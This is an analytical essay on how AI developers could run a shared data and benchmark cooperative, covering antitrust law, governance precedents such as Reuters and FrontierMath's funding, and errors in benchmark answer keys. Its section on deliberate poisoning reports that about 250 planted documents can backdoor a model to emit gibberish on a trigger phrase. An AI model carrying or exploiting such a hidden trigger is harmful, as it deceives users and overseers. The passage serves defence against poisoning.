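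Several writers argue that uncertainty about competition law discourages useful cooperation between AI developers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists pooling resources, joint safety tests and information sharing among the kinds of cooperation at risk. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, suggests that Congress could protect safety work with a safe harbour or an exemption like the one for sharing cybersecurity information. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that American developers are not working together to stop foreign competitors from copying their models' abilities.

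The clearest example is from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models but used only ones they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that often argues for lighter regulation, cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may have prevented them from doing more. The companies also had ordinary reasons not to show a rival an unreleased model, so this doesn't prove that the law was the obstacle. A shared keeper of tests could help with both problems, because it could test unreleased models without any developer seeing another's.

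### How EU law treats data pools

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, unless their benefits outweigh the harm and consumers get a fair share of those benefits. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

Europe's courts and regulators have looked at data pools more directly than America's. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Spanish register that lenders used to share borrowers' repayment records. It held that such a register does not normally restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot identify one another from the records, and every lender can join on equal terms. AI developers could design a cooperative to meet the second and third conditions. The first depends on the number of serious competitors, and the market for the most advanced models has few.

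A more recent case closely resembles AP's from 1945, because regulators again accepted the pool but objected to how its owners controlled admission. Insurance Ireland, a trade association, ran a database of claims that insurers used to detect fraud. In 2021 the European Commission told the association that it appeared to be restricting access unfairly and putting excluded insurers at a disadvantage in the Irish market. The next year the association promised to open the database to insurers on fair terms, whether or not they were members, and the Commission made the promise binding.

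Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, companies that buy jointly are unlikely to have market power if their combined share is no more than 15% of both the market in which they buy and the market in which they sell. The five biggest developers would far exceed that share as buyers, so they would need a detailed case for the benefits of buying together. A separate exemption for joint research applies to competitors with up to 25% of the market, but only if every partner gets full access to the results. If a dataset counted as research, the cooperative could not give richer members more of it under this exemption.

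### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies agreed to compete less and that subscribers will get less for their money, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Six days before the suit, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on the industry to slow AI development and improve safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

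The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour is not enough on its own, and four executives who publicly support the same idea may just share an opinion. Companies may also lobby the government together for regulation, and the plaintiffs do not object to that, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

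Amodei had anticipated the problem. In the essay, he asked the government to mediate safety talks between developers, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for some of them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, and the Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to protect themselves from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety rules and an exemption. Another senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates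 Risk*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most oppose a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. Several recommend the kind of advance letter that AP obtained in 2010. One suggests that a standards organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Another warns that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

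One expert cites a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition. This precedent is a bigger problem for an agreement to slow AI development than for a data cooperative, because developers that agree to slow down are asking a court to accept less competition in return for safety. Developers that share the cost of checked data can point to better and cheaper products, which are benefits competition law recognises.

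Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. But a cooperative could still risk breaking competition law if its members used its meetings to discuss a slowdown. Their agreement to share data would not protect the discussion, and the minutes could become evidence.

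### Rules that would lower the risk

The safest rules make the cooperative less useful for harming competitors. A developer that wants to keep data from its rivals would have little reason to join, while one that wants cheaper data would lose almost nothing.

1. Staff or outside trustees decide on applications, using published criteria. By the logic of AP's decree, no member should vote on applicants, since AI developers all compete with one another.
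2. A newcomer pays for its share of the data's remaining value, and the charge does not depend on whom it competes with.
3. Members may make, buy and sell data elsewhere, and may join competing pools.
4. The cooperative sets pay only for its own projects. Members negotiate separately with their own staff and suppliers, and experts may work for anyone.
5. The cooperative tells members how each batch of data scored against a published standard, but does not recommend that they avoid any supplier.
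6. Members send orders and unreleased models to staff who may not share them. Other members learn about a dataset when it is ready, and about a model's score only if its developer releases the result.
7. A competition lawyer approves the agenda and attends every meeting. Members do not discuss release dates, prices or the pace of development.
8. The cooperative files under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act within 90 days and reports each change of membership. If it includes several of the largest developers, it asks the Justice Department for a letter before it starts buying.

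## What would keep the body independent of those who pay for it?

The rules that lower a data cooperative's legal risk would have its staff or trustees decide who joins, handle members' orders and unreleased models, and report scores. But the members would still pay them, which would give a developer several ways to influence the cooperative. Governments would have other ways.

- A large payer can steer the choice of topics. A coding-tool company that supplies a third of the budget could get more programming tests and fewer medical ones without asking anyone to change a score.
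- A payer can see tests before its competitors do, and train its model on the skills they cover.
- A payer can threaten to leave when a result embarrasses it.
- The members can sell the whole body to one of its customers.
- A government can offer money or services in return for favours, or use its legal powers.

### Reuters and its trust

The news agency Reuters, like the Associated Press (AP), belonged to newspapers that used it. The Press Association bought it in 1925. During the Second World War, Reuters lost customers in Europe, and its chairman agreed to use government transmission facilities. In a Commons debate (Hansard, 1984), the Labour politician Austin Mitchell called this in effect a government subsidy. Reuters kept the arrangement secret, and people protested when they found out.

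To bring in other money, the Press Association sold half of Reuters to the London daily papers in 1941. Some members of Parliament objected. One pointed out that the BBC got much of its foreign news from Reuters, so doubts about the agency could spread to the BBC (Hansard, 1941). The owners responded by signing an agreement they called a trust, in which they promised to treat their ownership as "in the nature of a trust rather than an investment" and never to let one interest, group or faction take over Reuters. The Lord Chief Justice, England's most senior judge, appointed the trustees. According to The Spectator (1983), he also had to decide whether the owners could sell.

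The promise became expensive to keep when Reuters began selling financial data electronically to banks and traders. Its profit reached £50 million in 1983, and Mitchell estimated the company's value at £1 billion to £1.5 billion, which would make Rupert Murdoch's share worth £114 million and the Daily Mirror's £80 million. In Hansard (1983), the Attorney-General told the Commons that the 1941 document was either a charitable trust, an ordinary trust or just a shareholders' agreement. He was responsible only for charitable trusts and saw no evidence that it was one. The owners sold shares to the public in 1984.

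They preserved the 1941 principles by creating a separate company to hold one special share, the Founders Share. Nobody could hold more than 15% of Reuters, and a shareholder who went over the limit would lose its votes until the board had sold the excess (Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, 2017). If the new company's directors, known as trustees, believed that someone was seeking control, the share gave them enough votes to pass or defeat any resolution, according to Kelly in *Factbox*. For example, if a buyer had 60 of 100 votes and the other shareholders opposed it, the trustees could cast 21 votes with their single share and win by 61 to 60.

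Murdoch, a director of Reuters, was an early test when he built up a stake above 15%. The trustees told him to sell the excess or they would sell it for him, and he sold. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, a former Danish foreign minister who later chaired the trustees, heard this from his predecessor and told it to a former Reuters editor in *Principles and power*, published on The Baron, a website about Reuters.

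In 2008, however, the trustees exempted Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, from the 15% limit. Woodbridge was the main shareholder of the Canadian company Thomson, which bought Reuters that year for $17 billion, and the deal gave Woodbridge a majority of the combined company. According to The Baron's *End of an era*, the chairman of Reuters, Sir Denis Hamilton, had promised days after the 1984 flotation that the trustees would let no "marauder" get control.

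Ellemann-Jensen defended the decision by citing another of the principles, which commits Reuters to spending enough to remain a leading news organisation. By then Reuters was short of money. He remembered Impressionist paintings on the boardroom floor of the Fleet Street headquarters at his first meeting as a trustee. The paintings were gone by the next meeting, and the building by the one after that. He said that refusing Thomson would have left Reuters to "continue down the drain".

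In return, Woodbridge promised the trustees that it would vote in support of the principles, which now cover the whole of Thomson Reuters. If its holding falls to 35% or below, the trustees regain their earlier rights. *End of an era* also notes that Reuters became more financially secure than ever. But one family has controlled Reuters since 2008, even though the first principle still prohibits control by any single interest.

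Reuters's special share worked against Murdoch, but it could not supply the money the agency needed. The 1984 sale also shows that users who own an agency may prefer cash to control. If one developer offered the other members of a data cooperative more than its data was worth to them, they would have good reason to sell, and outsiders who relied on the cooperative's scores would have no say.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

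FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original, very hard mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch announced it in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record on it, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the problem set.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was still preparing as a held-out set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

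The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only those who asked, and many did not know.

OpenAI made only a verbal promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch's reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used them to guide the model's development. Nobody has shown otherwise, but outsiders cannot check a verbal promise. A developer could also gain from the problems without training on them, by using them to choose which kinds of mathematics to work on.

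The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the held-out set solved little, because OpenAI would still own those 50 problems and could read the questions. A company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them.

In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' scores. Epoch promised to own its future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access, tell all contributors who was paying, and name the funders whenever it released a benchmark.

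Epoch has since tried this with a set of unsolved math problems, each with a program that checks proposed solutions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that Epoch alone owns the benchmark and that anyone may buy access to the checking programs. Three outside mathematicians review the problems. A buyer whose model solves a problem must tell Epoch and the mathematician who proposed it, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. But OpenAI was the only buyer when the full version opened in July 2026, so other developers did not yet have the same access. The older problems keep their old terms, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses.

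Another group of mathematicians took money from the same industry on stricter terms. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four AI systems, including OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, on ten research problems with unpublished solutions. OpenAI and Anthropic had both donated to the project, without conditions. The organisers paid none of the money to their editors or directors, and the mathematicians who contributed problems agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. The organisers ran every test on a cloud account they controlled.

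Some of the companies' donations went to the referees who graded the solutions. But each system appeared under an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and the referees did not know whose work they were grading. The published results included some unflattering findings. For example, several solutions to one problem followed an author's earlier paper almost line by line without citing it.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

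Scale AI sold training data to competing companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. The stake carried no votes, according to *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* (Nguyen, 2025). Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its work on more powerful AI but kept his seat on Scale's board. Scale said it would remain an independent business.

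Fortune (2025) reported on 16 June that OpenAI's finance chief had said the company would keep working with Scale. Three days later, Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported that the company was winding down that work. Google, Scale's largest customer, also planned to leave, according to unnamed sources. Customers feared that Meta might learn what they were building.

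Meta could not outvote anyone at Scale, and these customers cared about what Wang and his colleagues knew, so a rule about votes would not have reassured them. A data cooperative would have a similar problem from the start if its members' employees sat on its board, because every director would work for a competitor of the other members. The cooperative would therefore need to keep its directors away from members' orders and unreleased models, as competition law also suggests.

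Scale's customers could leave quickly because other suppliers did similar work. People who used FrontierMath to compare models had no such choice, and Epoch reported in June 2025 that the benchmark was still popular. Members of a shared data body can therefore protect their own secrets by threatening to leave, but the public has no similar way to protect the integrity of the scores.

### Eight safeguards

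| Safeguard | Threat it meets | Main cost | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on any payer's share | Steering by a large payer; threats to leave | Smaller members pay more | Reuters, for shareholdings only |
| One member, one vote | Steering by a large payer | The largest payers may not join | MLCommons, among its voting members |
| Outside directors | Sale to one customer; tests that suit every member | Less knowledge of the work | Reuters |
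| Separate staff for editorial decisions | Pressure over results | Members cannot direct work they pay for | First Proof |
| Logged access | Early or private access to tests | Staff time | First Proof, in part |
| Published funding | Hidden influence, including by governments | Payers that want secrecy go elsewhere | Epoch AI; First Proof |
| Reserves | Threats to leave; sale under pressure | Money that buys no data | Epoch AI |
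| Fund that picks the assessors | Pressure over results | Developers cannot choose who tests them | A fund for AI safety research, in part |

### Caps and votes

With five members, the cap on each member's share cannot be below 20%, or their payments would not cover the whole cost. A slightly higher cap is possible but moves costs to smaller members. In the earlier example, where the cooperative costs 10 and charges partly by revenue, the largest member pays 3.5. A cap of 25% would cut its payment to 2.5 and raise the other four members' combined payments from 6.5 to 7.5, about 15% more each.

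Caps on members' payments also don't limit donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, and one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, has supplied about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million for which Epoch states an amount. Coefficient Giving doesn't sell AI models, so it has no score to protect, but it can still influence which topics Epoch studies. In March 2026, for example, it gave $2.74 million specifically for tracking data centres.

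Giving each member one vote would stop a large payer from dominating elections, as AP's bondholders once did, but members could still agree on something that suits them all. If every developer's model sometimes helped people make a poison, all five members might vote to test something else. MLCommons partly avoids this by giving votes to academics, who pay nothing and have no product to defend.

### Outside directors and the case for member control

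Outside directors would have less reason to vote for easy tests. Reuters chooses its trustees through a committee that includes two judges from the European Court of Human Rights and representatives of press associations and the Thomson Reuters board. The trustees are mostly eminent people from politics, business and diplomacy, and they must meet at least twice a year.

That gives them standing, but not always knowledge of the field. When Ellemann-Jensen spoke to The Baron, only four of the 16 trustees appeared to have worked in the media. They had long debated whether Breakingviews, the company's opinion service, was compatible with a promise of freedom from bias, without reaching a conclusion. Several AI models could come out between two trustee meetings. A retired judge could recognise a conflict of interest but would probably miss an error in the payroll test.

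Those who favour member control argue that users have the strongest reason to keep a service good. The Spectator (1941) found Parliament's worry about Reuters hard to understand, since the newspapers buying a half-share in the agency used its reports themselves. During the flotation debate, a speaker in the House of Lords acknowledged a similar argument, that press owners had an interest in impartial information (Hansard, 1984). Mitchell believed that AP was independent because it was supported by about 1,400 prosperous newspapers.

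The argument for member control is strong for training data. A member whose model wrongly learns that 15 + 3 litres leave the tank each minute has a worse product, so it will complain, and its engineers will know what to fix. A board of outsiders might spend the same money on data that nobody uses.

The case for member control is weaker for tests than for training data. A developer wants accurate results when it compares two versions of its own model, but flattering ones when it publishes a score. Rivals can check one another to some extent, since each wants the others' scores to be honest, but they have little reason to do so when honest scores would make them all look bad. Members could therefore reasonably control the budget for training data, while outside directors decide what happens to tests, results and any offer to buy the body. Expert staff and panels of physicians or programmers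 could advise the directors on content.

### Staff, access and open accounts

Even good directors cannot supervise every test, so the people who do the testing need protection. Thomson Reuters must give the trustees a chance to consult with it before it appoints or dismisses the editor-in-chief of Reuters. A data body could go further and let only its outside directors dismiss the head of testing. This would prevent members from removing that person for publishing a result they disliked.

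The hope of a better job can also influence staff. In 2025 an Epoch co-founder and three other employees left to start Mechanize, a company that makes data for training AI to do people's work. Nothing suggests that this affected their work at Epoch, but developers and their suppliers have good reason to hire people who know how tests are made. A ban on such jobs for a year after leaving would reduce the temptation, but it would also make hiring harder, because the same companies pay very well. First Proof could impose its shorter ban on contributors partly because they had university jobs.

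The body should keep a record of access to its tests that others can check. It could log who opened each item, when and why, and publish with every score a list of the developers that had seen any of the questions. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath would then have been listed next to o3's result. First Proof came close to this by running the systems itself and publishing the systems' logs along with the problems, solutions and referees' reports.

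The log also needs to include the people who supply tests. In September 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index of how well models find and fix security faults in software, together with an alliance of four companies. Two of the companies, Collinear AI and Vercel, each supplied a private held-out test, and the third test comes from researchers at Berkeley. IBM and Nvidia advised on the scope and method.

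This arrangement brings in expertise that a testing company would struggle to hire, and Artificial Analysis names the supplier of each test. But Collinear AI and Vercel know the answers to their own tests, and IBM and Nvidia make AI models that the index could rank. A shared data body that accepted tests in this way should forbid suppliers from selling the same material for training. It should also bar model makers from decisions about tests that will rank their models.

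Publishing the body's funding lets outsiders judge such conflicts. For this to work, the body has to publish it before contributors start work, which Epoch failed to do. Epoch now lists its contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but without the amounts, so readers cannot tell how much its budget depends on each. Published accounts should also include free computing and borrowed staff, since support does not always come as cash. Reuters' wartime subsidy, for example, took the form of transmission facilities.

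Openness helps against a government that offers money, but not against one that gives orders. In 1984 Mitchell described a subtler danger, that an oil-rich country might buy Reuters' financial service and then complain about a troublesome Reuters reporter. A data body that sold tests to governments could face the same pressure over a finding that embarrassed one of them. Having customers and funders in several countries would make that pressure easier to resist.

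### Reserves and long contracts

A member's threat to leave has less force if the body can survive its departure. Suppose five members each pay $10 million a year and one leaves after a bad result. A reserve of $20 million would replace its payments for two years, long enough to find another member or cut costs gradually. Building the reserve would cost each member $4 million once, enough to buy 4,000 medical questions at $1,000 each. Reuters shows the danger of running short of money. By Ellemann-Jensen's account, its trustees accepted Thomson's takeover because the agency could no longer afford to keep its leading position.

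The reserve should not be invested in the companies the body tests. Epoch holds some semiconductor and AI stocks in a diversified portfolio, and says this gives it more money when its work matters most. But it also gives Epoch a small financial interest in the industry's success. If the body did the same, a bad year for AI companies would shrink its reserve at the same time as their payments.

A long contract can provide some of the same protection. When Blackstone bought a majority of Thomson Reuters' financial data business in 2018, the business agreed to pay Reuters at least $325 million a year for news for 30 years. This made Reuters heavily dependent on one customer, but that customer could not easily leave over a story it disliked.

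### A common fund that picks the assessors

When a company pays its own inspector, the inspector risks losing a customer by finding a fault. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses this example to argue that AI developers should not choose and pay the people who assess their models.

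They propose a common fund instead. Each leading developer would pay in about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set standards for assessors, and choose and pay one for each job. Assessors would change companies after a set period, as auditors of listed British companies must. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and developers that retaliated would face sanctions.

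Suppose an assessor earns $10 million a year, half of it from one developer. If it criticises that developer's model and loses the contract, it loses half its income. Now suppose that five developers each pay $30 million into a fund, which pays the assessor $10 million, and the criticised developer withdraws. The fund shrinks by a fifth. If it cuts every assessor's pay by the same proportion, the critic loses $2 million, and assessors that said nothing also lose a fifth of their pay.

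The plan has partial precedents. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, set up an AI Safety Fund, which an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, initially ran. Koivula and Tlaie point to Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after an 1865 brewery explosion. The association became the first TÜV, the German name for a technical inspection body. This example also supports member control, since businesses organised the inspections themselves. But a faulty boiler could kill its owner's workers and destroy the building, so the owner wanted an honest inspection more than a developer wants an honest score.

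A shared data body could receive the fund's money and run the tests, or it could lend its tests to assessors chosen by the fund. Either way, developers would pay by a formula and have no say in who graded their models. The low end of the proposed range, $10 million from one company, is more than MLCommons' total revenue in 2024.

The fund would only move some of the pressure, because assessors would depend on whoever ran it. If it became the only large buyer of assessments, an assessor it stopped hiring would have no other large customer. The developers could still weaken the fund by leaving together, because payments are voluntary under Koivula and Tlaie's plan. To make this harder, members could commit for several years at a time, much as AP once required two years' notice before leaving, or a law could make the payments compulsory.

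## How would the data be checked?

Even an assessor that no developer can dismiss will publish misleading scores if the test's answer key is wrong. Several well-known AI tests have had many errors in their answer keys, although experts wrote and reviewed the questions.

### Errors in well-known tests

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions on many subjects, published by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Its reviewers did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The organisers then offered rewards for finding errors. By April 2025 they had removed every error that the public had correctly reported, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

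Many errors remained in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, noticed mistakes in the answer key while testing its agents on the chemistry and biology questions, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. FutureHouse then used AI tools and human reviewers to compare the answers with published research. About 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse later released a smaller set of vetted questions.

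FutureHouse had an interest in the result, because a wrong answer key lowers its own agents' scores. Phan and colleagues report that in the organisers' own check, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one expert's disagreement makes a question count as faulty, so much of the gap between the two reviews may come from how each defined an error. The organisers also started HLE-Rolling, a version of the test that they keep updating.

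*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, re-examined all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution separately, and AI models attempted each question eight times. Alibaba's own experts weighed the results and accepted 668 questions as published. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the others, and Alibaba's experts settled on a final version of 1,143. The remaining 689 are still undecided. Some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so not all of the 1,143 repaired questions had wrong answers.

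Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the corrections. Their ranking barely changed, but the gaps between them did. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 5.1 points behind Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max-Thinking on the original test and 1.8 points behind on the corrected one. Part of the rise could come from bias, because experts who see the models' answers while repairing a question may favour those answers.

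The mathematics test FrontierMath had errors too, though a second mathematician reviewed every problem. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. An early second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions, the wiki systems-analysis.ru reports. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

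Wrong answers do more damage when developers train on them. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can work out medical risk scores from patients' notes, and its makers used GPT-4 to help produce the answers. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the benchmark in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* and found that at least 27% of its answers were probably wrong or impossible to work out from the notes. They also trained one model on the original answers and another on recomputed ones. The model trained on recomputed answers scored 13.5 points higher on questions that physicians had answered themselves.

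### A checking procedure

A shared data body could check each item in seven steps.

1. The contributor states who wrote the item, which documents it relies on and what licence covers it. Staff reject items with unclear rights, as Mozilla Data Collective does.
2. The author writes out a full solution. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), which describes a mathematics test written at a workshop, reports that this step alone exposed several mistakes.
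3. Two experts answer the item independently, without seeing the author's answer or each other's.
4. If any of the three answers differ, another expert reads all the reasoning and decides. An item that the expert cannot settle is "undecided" and does not count towards scores.
5. Staff draw a random sample of finished items, and experts who have not seen them repeat the check.
6. The body publishes the error rate, its margin and its definition of an error.
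7. Staff correct faulty items, give them a new version number and notify every developer that downloaded them. If the items belong to a test, staff also recalculate the scores.

The body should announce how it will draw the sample before anyone starts checking, so that nobody can pick easy items. *MisleadQA* (2026), for example, ranked its 959 items by a code computed from a published number and took the top ones in each category, 150 in total. Two annotators passed 149 of them, but they assumed that the source facts were correct, and the faulty item stayed in the released version. A shared body would also have to check the source facts and correct any faulty items.

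Suppose an expert charges $150 an hour and needs an hour to check each medical question. Having two experts check 10,000 questions would cost $3 million, and if they disagreed on 15%, a third opinion on those would add $225,000. Writing the questions would cost $10 million at the earlier price of $1,000 each, so the checks would add about a third. Rechecking a sample of 400 with two new experts would cost $120,000. Hard mathematics problems would cost far more to check, because a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher several hours to solve.

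Recalling faulty items is the weakest step. MedCalc-Bench has two updated versions, but Ye and colleagues audited the original because it was the one in wide use. A developer also cannot remove a single wrong answer from a trained model and can only train on the corrected item later.

### Records of where items came from

A recall depends on knowing where each item came from and who has it. Croissant, a format that an MLCommons working group develops, is a common way to describe a dataset in text that software can read. A Croissant file lists the dataset's creators, licence, files and layout, and can include a checksum for each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing one character of a file changes its checksum, so a member can confirm that its copy is the one the body approved.

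Croissant mainly describes datasets and files, whereas a recall needs a record for each item. The record for the painkiller question might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and version | Medicine 0417, version 2 |
| Author | A hospital pharmacist, whom the body paid |
| Source | The national guideline on warfarin, with edition and page |
| Rights | The body owns the text; members may train on it |
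| Checks | Two physicians, working separately, chose paracetamol |
| Change | Version 2 specifies that the patient is an adult |
| Next review | When the guideline changes, or after two years |
| Copies | The members that downloaded it, with dates |

These records do not prevent contributors from lying, for example by claiming to have written a question they copied from a textbook. But once somebody noticed the copying, the body would know whose other questions to examine.

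### What a sample of 400 shows

Suppose the body has 10,000 items, and experts find 12 errors in a random sample of 400. The estimated error rate is 12/400 = 3%. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.017,

or about 1.7 percentage points either way. The true rate is therefore probably between 1.3% and 4.7%, which means 130 to 470 wrong items. Halving the margin would take a sample four times as large.

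Suppose model A scores two points higher than model B on these 10,000 items. With so many items, luck in the choice of questions would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.9 points. But two points is only 200 items, fewer than the 300 or so that probably have wrong answers.

The effect of the wrong items depends on how the models answer them. If 3% of items are wrong and A and B match the wrong answers equally often, A's two-point lead on the sound items shrinks only to 1.94 points. If B matches them more often, the lead can vanish. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports that one model agreed with wrong answers 78% of the time, while similar models did so 38%. That model may have seen the test's answers in training, or its developer may have tuned it too closely to such tests. If B had the same 40-point advantage on the wrong items, A's lead would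 shrink to about 0.7 points, and at a 4.7% error rate it would almost disappear.

If two models score two points apart, the body should have experts recheck the items that only one model got right before it ranks the models. Items that both got right or both got wrong don't affect the gap.

A low error rate for the whole store can also hide a high rate in one subject. If the sample of 400 covers eight subjects equally, each gets 50 items. Even if experts find no errors in those 50, the subject's true error rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. The estimate is even less certain when items are related. *VeRA* (2026), which describes a way to generate new mathematics problems from old ones, reports that experts found no errors in 209 generated problems. If the problems are treated as independent, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.4%. But some came from the same answer program,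 so one fault could cause errors in several. Counting each of the 149 families of problems once raises the limit to 2.0%.

Errors in a test can also hide a model's real weaknesses, because developers may blame the last few failures on the test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes fifteen popular tests revised to remove wrong and ambiguous items. Leading models still failed some primary-school arithmetic problems on the revised tests.

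### Deliberate poisoning

A contributor could also plant bad data on purpose, which researchers call poisoning. Members of a cooperative would have a special motive to do this, because a member could weaken its rivals' models by submitting faulty tasks and leaving them out of its own training.

A poisoned item can be free of false statements. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its prompt. About the same number worked on small models and on models trained on more than 20 times as much data. Two physicians checking an otherwise correct medical answer would have no reason to notice an odd phrase in it.

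Random sampling is also a poor way to find a few planted items. If a contributor hides ten among 10,000, a sample of 400 has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them.

Governments have already tried to mislead AI systems through the web. Euronews (2025) describes tests in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots whether a Moldovan politician had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a fake report that imitated a Romanian news outlet and used an AI-generated voice. Six chatbots repeated it as fact, and several cited sites in a Russian propaganda network. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes another test a year later, in which chatbots mostly debunked false stories from Russia, China and Iran, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The tests used different questions,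 so they do not show how much chatbots improved. In both, the danger came mainly from pages that the chatbots looked up, but a careless contributor could copy the same pages into training data. Checkers should therefore open the original source of a claim and not rely on a page that quotes it.

To limit the damage, the body can cap each contributor's share of any subject and choose checkers from different employers, none of them the contributor. Rewriting items in a standard style would remove many hidden phrases. Staff could also train one small model with a contributor's batch and another without it, then compare the results, as some Chinese developers do with data they buy. If staff find a planted item, they can use the records to withdraw everything that contributor supplied.

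### How far AI systems can do the checking

Experts' time is expensive, so the body will want AI systems to do some of the checking. Recent results suggest that these systems are useful for choosing which items experts should review, but not for making the final decision.

Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven tests. On a sound item, stronger models match the official answer more often than weaker ones. When the official answer is wrong, the pattern is often reversed. Land and Bikel ranked the items by how clearly each showed the reversed pattern, and 95% of the top 200 had wrong official answers. However, they mostly relied on another model, GPT-5.4, to decide which answers were wrong, so their method could miss a mistake that all the strongest models make.

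The method also missed many of the errors that GPT-5.4 found. It flagged 874 items, of which about 700 (81%) were wrong or had no single best answer. Roughly 500 of the unflagged items (3%) had the same problems. A body that checked only flagged items would have missed about two-fifths of the faulty ones, so it would still need to check a random sample of all items.

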